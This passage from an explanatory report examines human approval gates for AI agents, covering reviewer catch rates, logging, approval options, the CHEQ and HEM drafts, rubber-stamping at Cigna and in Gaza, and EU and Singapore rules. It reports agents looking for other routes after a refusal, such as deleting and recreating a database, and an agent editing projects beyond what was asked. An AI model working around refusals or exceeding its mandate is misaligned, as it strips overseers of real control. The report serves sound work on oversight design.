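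More false alarms may be acceptable. In the earlier estimates for the ledger, a reviewer who refuses 1% of good requests catches 29% of bad ones, and one who refuses 3% catches 46%. If planting tests moved a reviewer from the first rate to the second, the reviewer would stop about 0.85 more unwanted actions per 1,000 requests and refuse about 20 more good ones. At $5 per wrong refusal and $5 in total for the time spent on ten tests, planting them would save money if an unwanted action cost more than about $120.

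Feedback after every decision could undo some of this. Caruso and colleagues found that it makes people more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because most of it confirms that nothing was there. An approval gate should therefore probably give feedback on the planted requests but not after each routine approval.

A catch rate measured this way applies only while the tests continue. If the operator stops planting bad requests, they become rarer again, and reviewers will probably miss a larger share of them.

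### What an operator can log

Hsu, a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks, and colleagues propose planted requests as one of several measures. Their working draft classifies agents by how much they do without a person. Under the draft, a bank could not claim that people approve an agent's important actions just because the software prompts them to. If the logs show that people approve requests reflexively, the bank would have to put the agent in a more autonomous class, where it handles the whole task and asks a person only when it needs help.

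Hsu and colleagues suggest looking at decision times, edits, refusals and whether the request names the specific thing the action will affect. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and auditing past decisions later.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | That an approval came too fast for anyone to have read the request | Whether a slow reviewer was thinking or away from the desk |
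| Edits | That the reviewer engaged with some details | Whether they read the requests they left unchanged |
| Refusals | The most bad requests they could have caught | Whether they refused the right ones |
| Evidence opened | That they opened report.csv before answering | Whether they noticed the raw rows |
| Second look at a sample | Mistakes in real approvals | Rare mistakes, unless the sample is large |
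| Planted requests | How many known mistakes they catch | How they handle mistakes nobody thought to plant |

The spread of decision times is more informative than the average. A reviewer who takes one second over half their requests and 15 seconds over the rest averages eight seconds, but probably isn't reading the first half. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people take longer over more complex actions. Someone who spends four seconds each on a file search and an email with a confidential attachment is probably not reading the email request.

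Any of these measures becomes less useful if reviewers know their employer judges them by it. They can wait before clicking, open a file without reading it, or refuse a harmless request now and then. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that the logs are a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could reuse to evaluate staff.

Checking a sample of real approvals is harder to game, but as with planted requests, rare events are a problem. Under the earlier assumptions, a reviewer who catches 60% of unwanted actions lets through two per 1,000 requests, or about 0.2% of what they approve. Someone who carefully rechecks 300 random approvals has about an even chance of finding no mistakes. Sampling more heavily from emails, payments and deletions would find more of the mistakes that matter, but the share of mistakes in that sample would not apply to approvals in general.

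## What follows a yes, a no, an edit or silence

A reviewer who notices the problem with report.csv still has to choose an answer, and the effect of that answer depends on the software. A "yes" can approve one email or every later one as well, and a "no" can end the task or lead the agent to try to finish it another way.

### What a yes allows

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a project's tests. The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation offers four answers:

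| Answer | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Yes | The command runs once |
| Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test * | The command runs, and later "npm test" commands in the project run without a prompt |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | The command runs, and a second model reviews later actions in the person's place |
| No | The command does not run |

Two of the three approval options reduce later prompts, but the prompt has no option to ban a command permanently. To do that, the user has to open a separate permissions menu and add a rule.

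The asterisk stands for any text, so the user sees one command but approves every command that matches the pattern. Claude Code offers a broader approval only when the prompt can show everything that approval would allow. If the agent chains several commands together, one click can save up to five rules, one for each part that needed approval.

Suppose a saved rule covers 200 later actions, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of being unwanted, as in the earlier example. There is a 63% chance that at least one unwanted action will go ahead without a reviewer seeing it. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to an entire workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the developer hadn't asked for.

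Users can remove a saved rule while the agent is working, and the change applies from its next call. They can also add an "ask" rule, which takes priority over the saved one. Both remedies depend on someone remembering that the broad rule exists.

On most Claude Code prompts, reviewers can attach a comment to a one-time yes or no. After a yes, Claude Code runs the action before passing the comment to the agent. If a reviewer answered "yes" to the invoice email and typed "but totals only", the email would go out with the raw rows before the agent received the condition. The reviewer would have to answer "no" with the same comment for the agent to receive the condition before sending anything.

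### Tying approval to the exact action

Just before a call runs, the gate has to compare its tool, recipient, attachment and every other argument with the details the reviewer saw, and request approval again if any of them has changed. Otherwise, the action that runs can differ from the one the reviewer approved.

For report.csv, the comparison should include the file's contents as well as its name. The software can do this with a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the contents change. It calculates the fingerprint when it shows the request and again before it sends the email.

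An approval should also work only once. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes that a named person sign the exact action with a digital key only they hold, and that the software accept that signature only once. In *counter-sign*, Kumaresan (2026) proposes a similar system in which an agent can propose an action but never authorise it. Kumaresan notes that many current approvals are just a button in a chat tool or a setting inside one company's platform, which makes them hard to verify afterwards.

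A signature can establish who approved an action and what the action was, but not whether the approver read the request. Someone who approves the invoice email without reading the request would still leave a flawless record.

### Refusing with and without a reason

In Claude Code's main conversation, a "no" without a comment stops the agent's current turn. If the user adds a comment, such as "the auditor should get totals only", the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and keeps working, so the user doesn't have to restart the task.

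Some systems let the agent continue after a bare refusal. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, described the problem with this in a June 2026 interview with The Register. His example, reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, is an agent that has to upgrade a database and settles on deleting and recreating it. When told that it lacks permission to delete the database, the agent looks for another way to reach the same goal.

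Brandwine said Amazon got "dramatically better results" when it explained that the action would disrupt live systems and told the agent to avoid such disruption. According to Clubic, Brandwine recommends putting the constraint in the original instructions. This makes sense, since "permission denied" rules out one method without identifying the harm to avoid. But neither report gives figures or describes a controlled comparison, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

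An agent is often right to continue after a refusal. In OpenAI's internal example, described earlier, the agent found a safer way forward after four of seven refusals. But it is hard to tell a safer method from another route to the same harm. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that an agent stopped asking but kept working after the developer refused several requests. The developer felt it had worked around the refusals.

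Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach. For example, "Don't send report.csv" blocks one file, while "Don't give the auditor individual invoice rows" covers any file or message that contains them. Software can easily block a single file, but enforcing the broader refusal requires software that can trace where the data went, like Hossain's monitor, or a model that can judge the contents. If the product only passes the refusal to the agent, the agent may ignore it or lose it when its context is compacted, like any other instruction.

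Repeated attempts also give the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. A reviewer who catches 60% of unwanted actions has about a 22% chance of catching three in a row, if each decision is independent. In practice, refusing the first action might make the reviewer more alert to the next.

Claude Code's auto mode limits such attempts by handing over to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Until then, the agent receives an instruction after each block to find a safer path and not try to get around the refusal. If the agent reaches either limit while running without an interface for asking a person, the software ends the process.

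The limit of three catches an agent that keeps trying to get the same result, and the limit of 20 catches one whose blocked attempts are spread among permitted actions. Isolated mistakes by the screening model should rarely trigger either limit. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate given earlier, the model would screen about 5,000 harmless actions before wrongly blocking 20. However, if the model misinterprets the task, it could block the same harmless action three times, and a person could then correct the mistake.

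### Changing the action before approving it

A reviewer can sometimes fix a request instead of refusing it. Anthropic's developer toolkit lets a product edit a tool call before running it, for example to correct a file path or add a limit.

Editing works well for mistakes in the call itself, such as a wrong address or an extra zero in a payment. It is less useful for the invoice email, because changing the recipient or the file's name won't turn raw rows into totals. Unless a file of totals already exists, the reviewer has to refuse and explain what they want.

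Reviewers make mistakes too, so the gate should check an edited call against the same rules as the original. It should also update the decision summary, which would otherwise describe an action that won't happen. The agent needs to receive the edit as well. Otherwise, if a reviewer reduces a payment from $5,000 to $500, the agent may use the original amount in its later work and final report.

People usually edit a plan by commenting on it. In Cortex Code, Snowflake's coding agent, a user can reject a plan and explain what to change. The agent then stays in planning mode, revises the plan and asks for approval again, according to Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input*.

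### When nobody answers

If the reviewer doesn't answer, the software can keep waiting, refuse the action, run it, or ask someone else. A veto window runs it, so the reviewer has to see the notice in time and also recognise the problem:

**share of bad actions stopped = share of notices seen in time × share of bad actions caught when seen**

If a reviewer sees 60% of notices in time and catches 60% of the bad actions they see, the veto window stops 36% of bad actions (0.6 × 0.6). Even a reviewer who caught every bad action they saw would stop only 60%. With the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's tester study, the window would stop about 8%.

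A longer window helps only if it makes someone more likely to look. Ten minutes may be enough during the working day, but at three in the morning it may be no better than one minute. The real figure could also be lower than the formula gives, because a countdown may rush people who see the notice.

The table compares the other options for a hypothetical reviewer who answers 60% of requests in time, catches 60% of the bad actions among them and refuses 5% of the good ones. A second person, if there is one, is assumed to perform equally well on the requests that reach them.

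| What the software does without an answer | Bad actions stopped | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the action | 36% | 3% |
| Asks a second person, then runs it | 50% | 4% |
| Keeps waiting until the reviewer answers | 60% | 5% |
| Asks a second person, then refuses | 66% | 20% |
| Refuses | 76% | 43% |

Refusing when nobody answers stops the most bad actions, but only because it blocks every unanswered request, including those for 40% of the good actions. This may be acceptable if the agent can ask again later. Asking a second person before refusing avoids more than half of those unnecessary refusals.

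Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* includes sample code for expense approvals that sends a reminder if a request is unanswered after four hours and forwards the request to a manager after 24. The manager needs enough information to decide. A manager who receives the invoice request may not know that the user asked for "summary totals only", so the request has to include that restriction.

A veto window's main advantage over waiting for an answer is that it doesn't hold up the work. In the earlier cost example, each review costs about $0.75, including the cost of good actions refused by mistake. Waiting means reviewing the 40% of requests that a veto window would let through unseen, which adds $0.30 per request. If the delay costs another $1 per request, waiting adds $1.30 in total. It stops an extra 24% of unwanted actions, or 0.12% of all actions, so it is worth the cost if an unwanted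 action would lose more than about $1,100.

### Keeping a paused task for seconds or days

Software can save a paused run and resume it later, so an approval can take far longer than a few seconds. Cloudflare offers one method for approvals that usually take minutes and another that can wait for months or years.

Cloudflare also has a method for cases where a model writes a short program that calls several tools. It works as follows:

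1. The program reaches a call that needs approval.
2. The software records the tool and its arguments, then stops the program before the call runs.
3. After approval, the software starts the same program again from the beginning.
4. For each call that had already finished, the software supplies the saved result instead of repeating the call.
5. When the program reaches the approved call, the software runs it, and the program continues.

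The fourth step matters because repeating a call could send the same email or make the same payment twice. But saved results can become outdated. If a supplier corrects an invoice during a three-day wait, the program will continue with the old figures. The reviewer's approval will still match the exact call, even though the totals are wrong.

After a long pause, the gate should check whether the user still wants the task done and whether the information it was based on has changed. It should also apply the current permission rules, in case someone has withdrawn permission. *Auto Mode*, an unofficial guide to Claude Code, describes a way to pause a session at a tool call and repeat the permission check when the session resumes.

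### Two proposed protocols

Products handle all of this in their own ways. Two proposals for a common method, CHEQ and HEM, are individual Internet-Drafts, and neither is a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. They expire after six months unless their authors renew them.

Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025), in *CHEQ*, propose that the service an agent is using should ask for confirmation. In their example, a user wants an economy flight, but the agent misreads the conversation and tries to book business class. With CHEQ, the booking would go like this:

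1. The agent sends the booking request to the airline.
2. The airline's software recognises that the request comes from an agent and that its policy requires confirmation. It replies that it has accepted the request but does not book the flight yet.
3. The user logs in to a confirmation page, which shows the flight, date and price from the airline's own records.
4. If the user accepts, the confirmation server signs those details and returns them to the airline, which makes the booking.
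5. The agent checks a separate web address until the result is available.

The agent's model does not write the confirmation page, so it can't misstate the price there. The user can also enter private details, such as a bank account number, without giving them to the agent.

However, the service may not have a record of what the user originally asked for. An email provider could show the auditor's address and the filename report.csv, but it would not have the instruction "summary totals only". CHEQ would reliably tie the approval to the email, but it would not help the reviewer see what was wrong with it. The draft also left the details of the signatures undecided. Rosenberg and colleagues did not renew it, and it expired in April 2026.

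*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) focuses more on what happens while the agent waits and after someone answers. It proposes separate control software that blocks the agent from changing anything until a person decides. The agent can still read information and plan. If someone cancels the wider task during the wait, the software ends the session and withdraws the request.

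The reviewer has six possible answers: approve, approve with conditions, choose a different action, end the session, ask for more time, or approve extra resources for a task that is running out of them. An approval works once and does not override the system's other rules. The reviewer's signature covers the request's ID but not the details of the action, so anyone checking the approval also has to verify the software's signature on the original request.

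Sato's draft includes an ordinary "no" only for certain confirmations before an action, and it is undecided whether this should become a full answer. For most requests, a reviewer who wants to stop an action must propose a different one or end the session. Ending the session requires a written reason and approving usually doesn't, so a tired reviewer would find it easier to approve.

HEM also requires the operator to decide in advance what happens if a reviewer doesn't respond. Each reviewer gets at least 60 seconds. The software can then ask the next person on a list, suspend the work, end the session or, in limited cases, approve the action. It can't approve an action by default if the operator has classed it as high-value. If nobody on the list answers, the software must suspend the work or end the session.

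In CHEQ, the service's policy determines whether to request confirmation, although Sato, in contrasting CHEQ with HEM, says the agent chooses. The more important difference is that CHEQ would protect users only when they deal with services that adopt it, while HEM would apply only to agents running under compatible control software.

HEM's current version dates from September 2026 and expires in March 2027. Its "Standards Track" label is only Sato's intended status for it. An earlier version lacked the definitions of the six answers and the rules for silence, but Sato later restored both. HEM doesn't yet cover what reviewers should have to do when they receive a request, or how to tell genuine oversight from oversight in name only. Sato has left both for a future document.

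## Approvals lasting seconds in insurance and war, and what the law requires

Courts and regulators already face the problem that Sato's draft leaves for later, because insurers and armies also ask people to approve what a machine proposes. In two prominent cases, people reportedly did so in seconds.

### Denying insurance claims in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, according to Cigna's internal documents. That is enough time to read about five words at the average reading speed given earlier.

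Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares the treatment on a claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for it. If the two don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor to sign the denial. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening any patient files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds.

That is 0.2 seconds per claim, much faster than the average in the documents, but the doctor was describing only the time spent clicking. One of Cigna's doctors denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly six times the hours in a full-time job over that period, so the doctor could not have reviewed each claim carefully.

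Cigna had little financial reason to slow down. Reviewing a cheap claim properly could cost more than paying it, so the company had often just paid, until PxDx made it cheap to refuse. Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead it to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test and won seven months after the test, when an outside doctor found it necessary. In the earlier cost formula, Cigna paid for the review (c), but patients bore most of the loss from a bad approval (L).

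Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it created PxDx to pay routine claims faster. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give a different one. They said doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

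### What the court has decided about Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) held that the plan's plain language does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

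The ruling comes close to a legal test for rubber-stamping, but Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors had failed to review claims, because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. He also relied on the wording of these particular plans, and a plan that promised only "human approval" might have led to a different result. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money.

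The case continues. Two of the original six plaintiffs remained in August, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On October 30, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

### Approving targets in 20 seconds

The second case comes from the war in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of people as suspected militants, with little human oversight. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one source said officers often acted as a "rubber stamp". The source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male.

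Six intelligence officers spoke anonymously to Abraham, so the 20-second figure is a recollection, unlike Cigna's 1.2 seconds, which came from company records. One officer, quoted by Utrecht University, described reviewing dozens of targets a day and having "zero added-value as a human". Reviewing 60 targets at 20 seconds each would take only 20 minutes, so unless the officers had much other work, their speed can't be explained by the number of cases, as Cigna's can.

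Diario TI's *Qué se sabe de la tecnología que Israel usa para elegir objetivos* reports that, according to the sources, Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people and officers knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to everyone on the list, up to about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male can't reveal that he is the wrong man, so an officer could do this check perfectly and still miss most of the errors. Similarly, the programmers could not find the bug by rerunning an example that didn't expose it.

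The Israeli military calls the reports "completely false". In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. IDF rules require an analyst to examine the evidence independently and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target. A commander then makes a separate decision on each strike.

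Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts partly agree. In both, a person is involved after a machine has made the first assessment, but they differ on what that person does. The military mainly describes its rules, while the officers describe what they say happened, so the rules could exist even if officers ignored them. The officers may also have described only one of several approvals. Later approvals would add protection only if those reviewers examined the evidence themselves.

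Outsiders can't easily resolve this. Diario TI cites a critic who objects that nobody can check the anonymous accounts against specific orders or strikes. UA.News' *Israel indicts military personnel over Gaza actions* reports that Israel's military prosecutor announced several indictments over conduct in Gaza in November 2026 but did not specify the offences. Anews' *No Israeli soldier prosecuted over use of Palestinians as human shields* (2026) reports that the International Court of Justice is still considering South Africa's genocide case against Israel. None of these proceedings has produced a public finding on whether 20 seconds was enough.

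### How these cases compare with approving an agent's actions

| | Cigna | Lavender, as the officers describe it | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | Denial of a claim | A person as a target | An action such as an email |
| Time per approval | 1.2 s on average | About 20 s | About 8 to 39 s in the experiments described earlier |
| Who suffers from a bad approval | The patient | Anyone the strike hits | Often the user or employer, sometimes others |
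| Possible remedy | Appeal | None | Depends on the action |

In all three cases, the software does most of the work and the person can approve the result without looking at the evidence behind it. Organisations can also encourage speed. Cigna, for example, sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

But neither case tested approval from a written summary. PxDx matched codes against a list. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock says Lavender gave each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. She says everyone above a chosen threshold became a target, which the military denies. A better explanation on screen might have helped the reviewers, or they might have ignored it.

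PxDx also applied the same list to every claim, so experts could find bad entries by carefully reviewing a sample of denials. An agent's mistakes are more varied, so checking 100 of its past emails might reveal nothing about the one with report.csv.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and an agent that emails invoices would not normally count as high-risk.

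Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
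- stop the system

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

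The Act does not say how long a review must take. An approval gate clearly lets a person override the system, even in five seconds, but it is much less clear that they can interpret the output correctly from a summary in that time. If an agent proposes to reject a job applicant for "insufficient experience", the reviewer needs enough time and information to check whether the agent misread the CV.

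Article 14 requires only that people can stay aware of automation bias, not that they overcome it. A company could give reviewers an hour of training on the bias and then send them 500 requests a day. It is unclear whether that would count as effective oversight, because Article 14 is mainly about what the design makes possible, not how many mistakes reviewers catch.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Even for these checks, the Act sets no minimum time.

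### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is based on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

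Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" on each one. Human involvement has to be meaningful, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. If an employee routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

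In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the automated part might have been left with no company responsible for it, since SCHUFA didn't decide on the loan and the bank hadn't calculated the score.

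Article 22 would therefore probably still apply to a loan refusal approved in five seconds if the reviewer nearly always follows the score. Such an approval would also be a poor answer to a customer who demands human intervention. But the court did not define how heavily a decision must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. A high rate of agreement with the score doesn't prove carelessness, so logs of what reviewers opened and changed would be better evidence.

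The ruling also concerned a score that one company passed to another. Its reasoning may extend to an agent and a reviewer inside the same company, but the court did not decide that. Most agent actions fall outside Article 22. For example, sending report.csv to the auditor is not a decision about a person, though it could break other data protection rules.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who argue that the distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple because automation bias can distort decisions that people formally control.

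### Singapore's guidance for banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, addresses agents more directly. Its guidelines on AI risk call for controls proportionate to the risk. A companion framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, covers how to authorise and record agents' actions and when to escalate them to a person. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB describes both in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times.

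Under a proportionate approach, a five-second approval could be enough for a small, reversible change. Pan suggests that an agent assembling documents within tight permissions may not need approval, while a large transfer to a new counterparty may need human judgment. If the reviewer saw only a short summary of such a transfer, the bank would have trouble explaining what risk the approval controlled.

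Proportionality does not determine how many bad transfers a reviewer must catch. Pan says no single formula can judge whether a checkpoint works, and the industry still needs evidence. Banks also have a financial reason to prefer quick reviews. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. If the cost of oversight is proportional to review time, halving that time would cut the agent's variable running costs by more than a third.

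### Who takes the blame

If the reviewer approves the invoice email after five seconds and the auditor receives the raw rows, the company will probably blame the reviewer first. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that this is often unfair. She called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, quotes her as writing that the human may become a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails.

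Elish's argument about control applies to the reviewer of report.csv, who did not choose how many requests to receive, what the summary left out or how the software tracked the file. Blaming the reviewer also leaves those causes in place, so the next reviewer is likely to make the same mistake.

There is still a good case for naming an approver. Without one, the employer can blame the software maker, and the software maker can blame the user's settings. A named person can be asked what they knew, and also has a reason to read the request. Pan similarly says that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

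But an approval can also protect the organisation instead of holding anyone to account. Cigna relied on its doctors' involvement as a legal defence. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) alleges that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If so, adding more approvals would make a bad process look better.

The laws and guidelines described here put most of the responsibility on organisations. The AI Act places duties on providers and on the organisations that use their systems, the GDPR on whoever controls the data processing, and Singapore's guidelines on financial institutions. The patients sued Cigna, not its doctors. These rules do not prevent an employer from disciplining the employee who gave the approval.

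Both arguments can be right if responsibility depends on what each person could know and change. If a reviewer saw "This email would send the auditor raw invoice rows" beside "summary totals only", had time to read both and still approved, the reviewer should answer for that decision. If the screen showed only "Send report.csv to the auditor", most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the request or decided that it was good enough.
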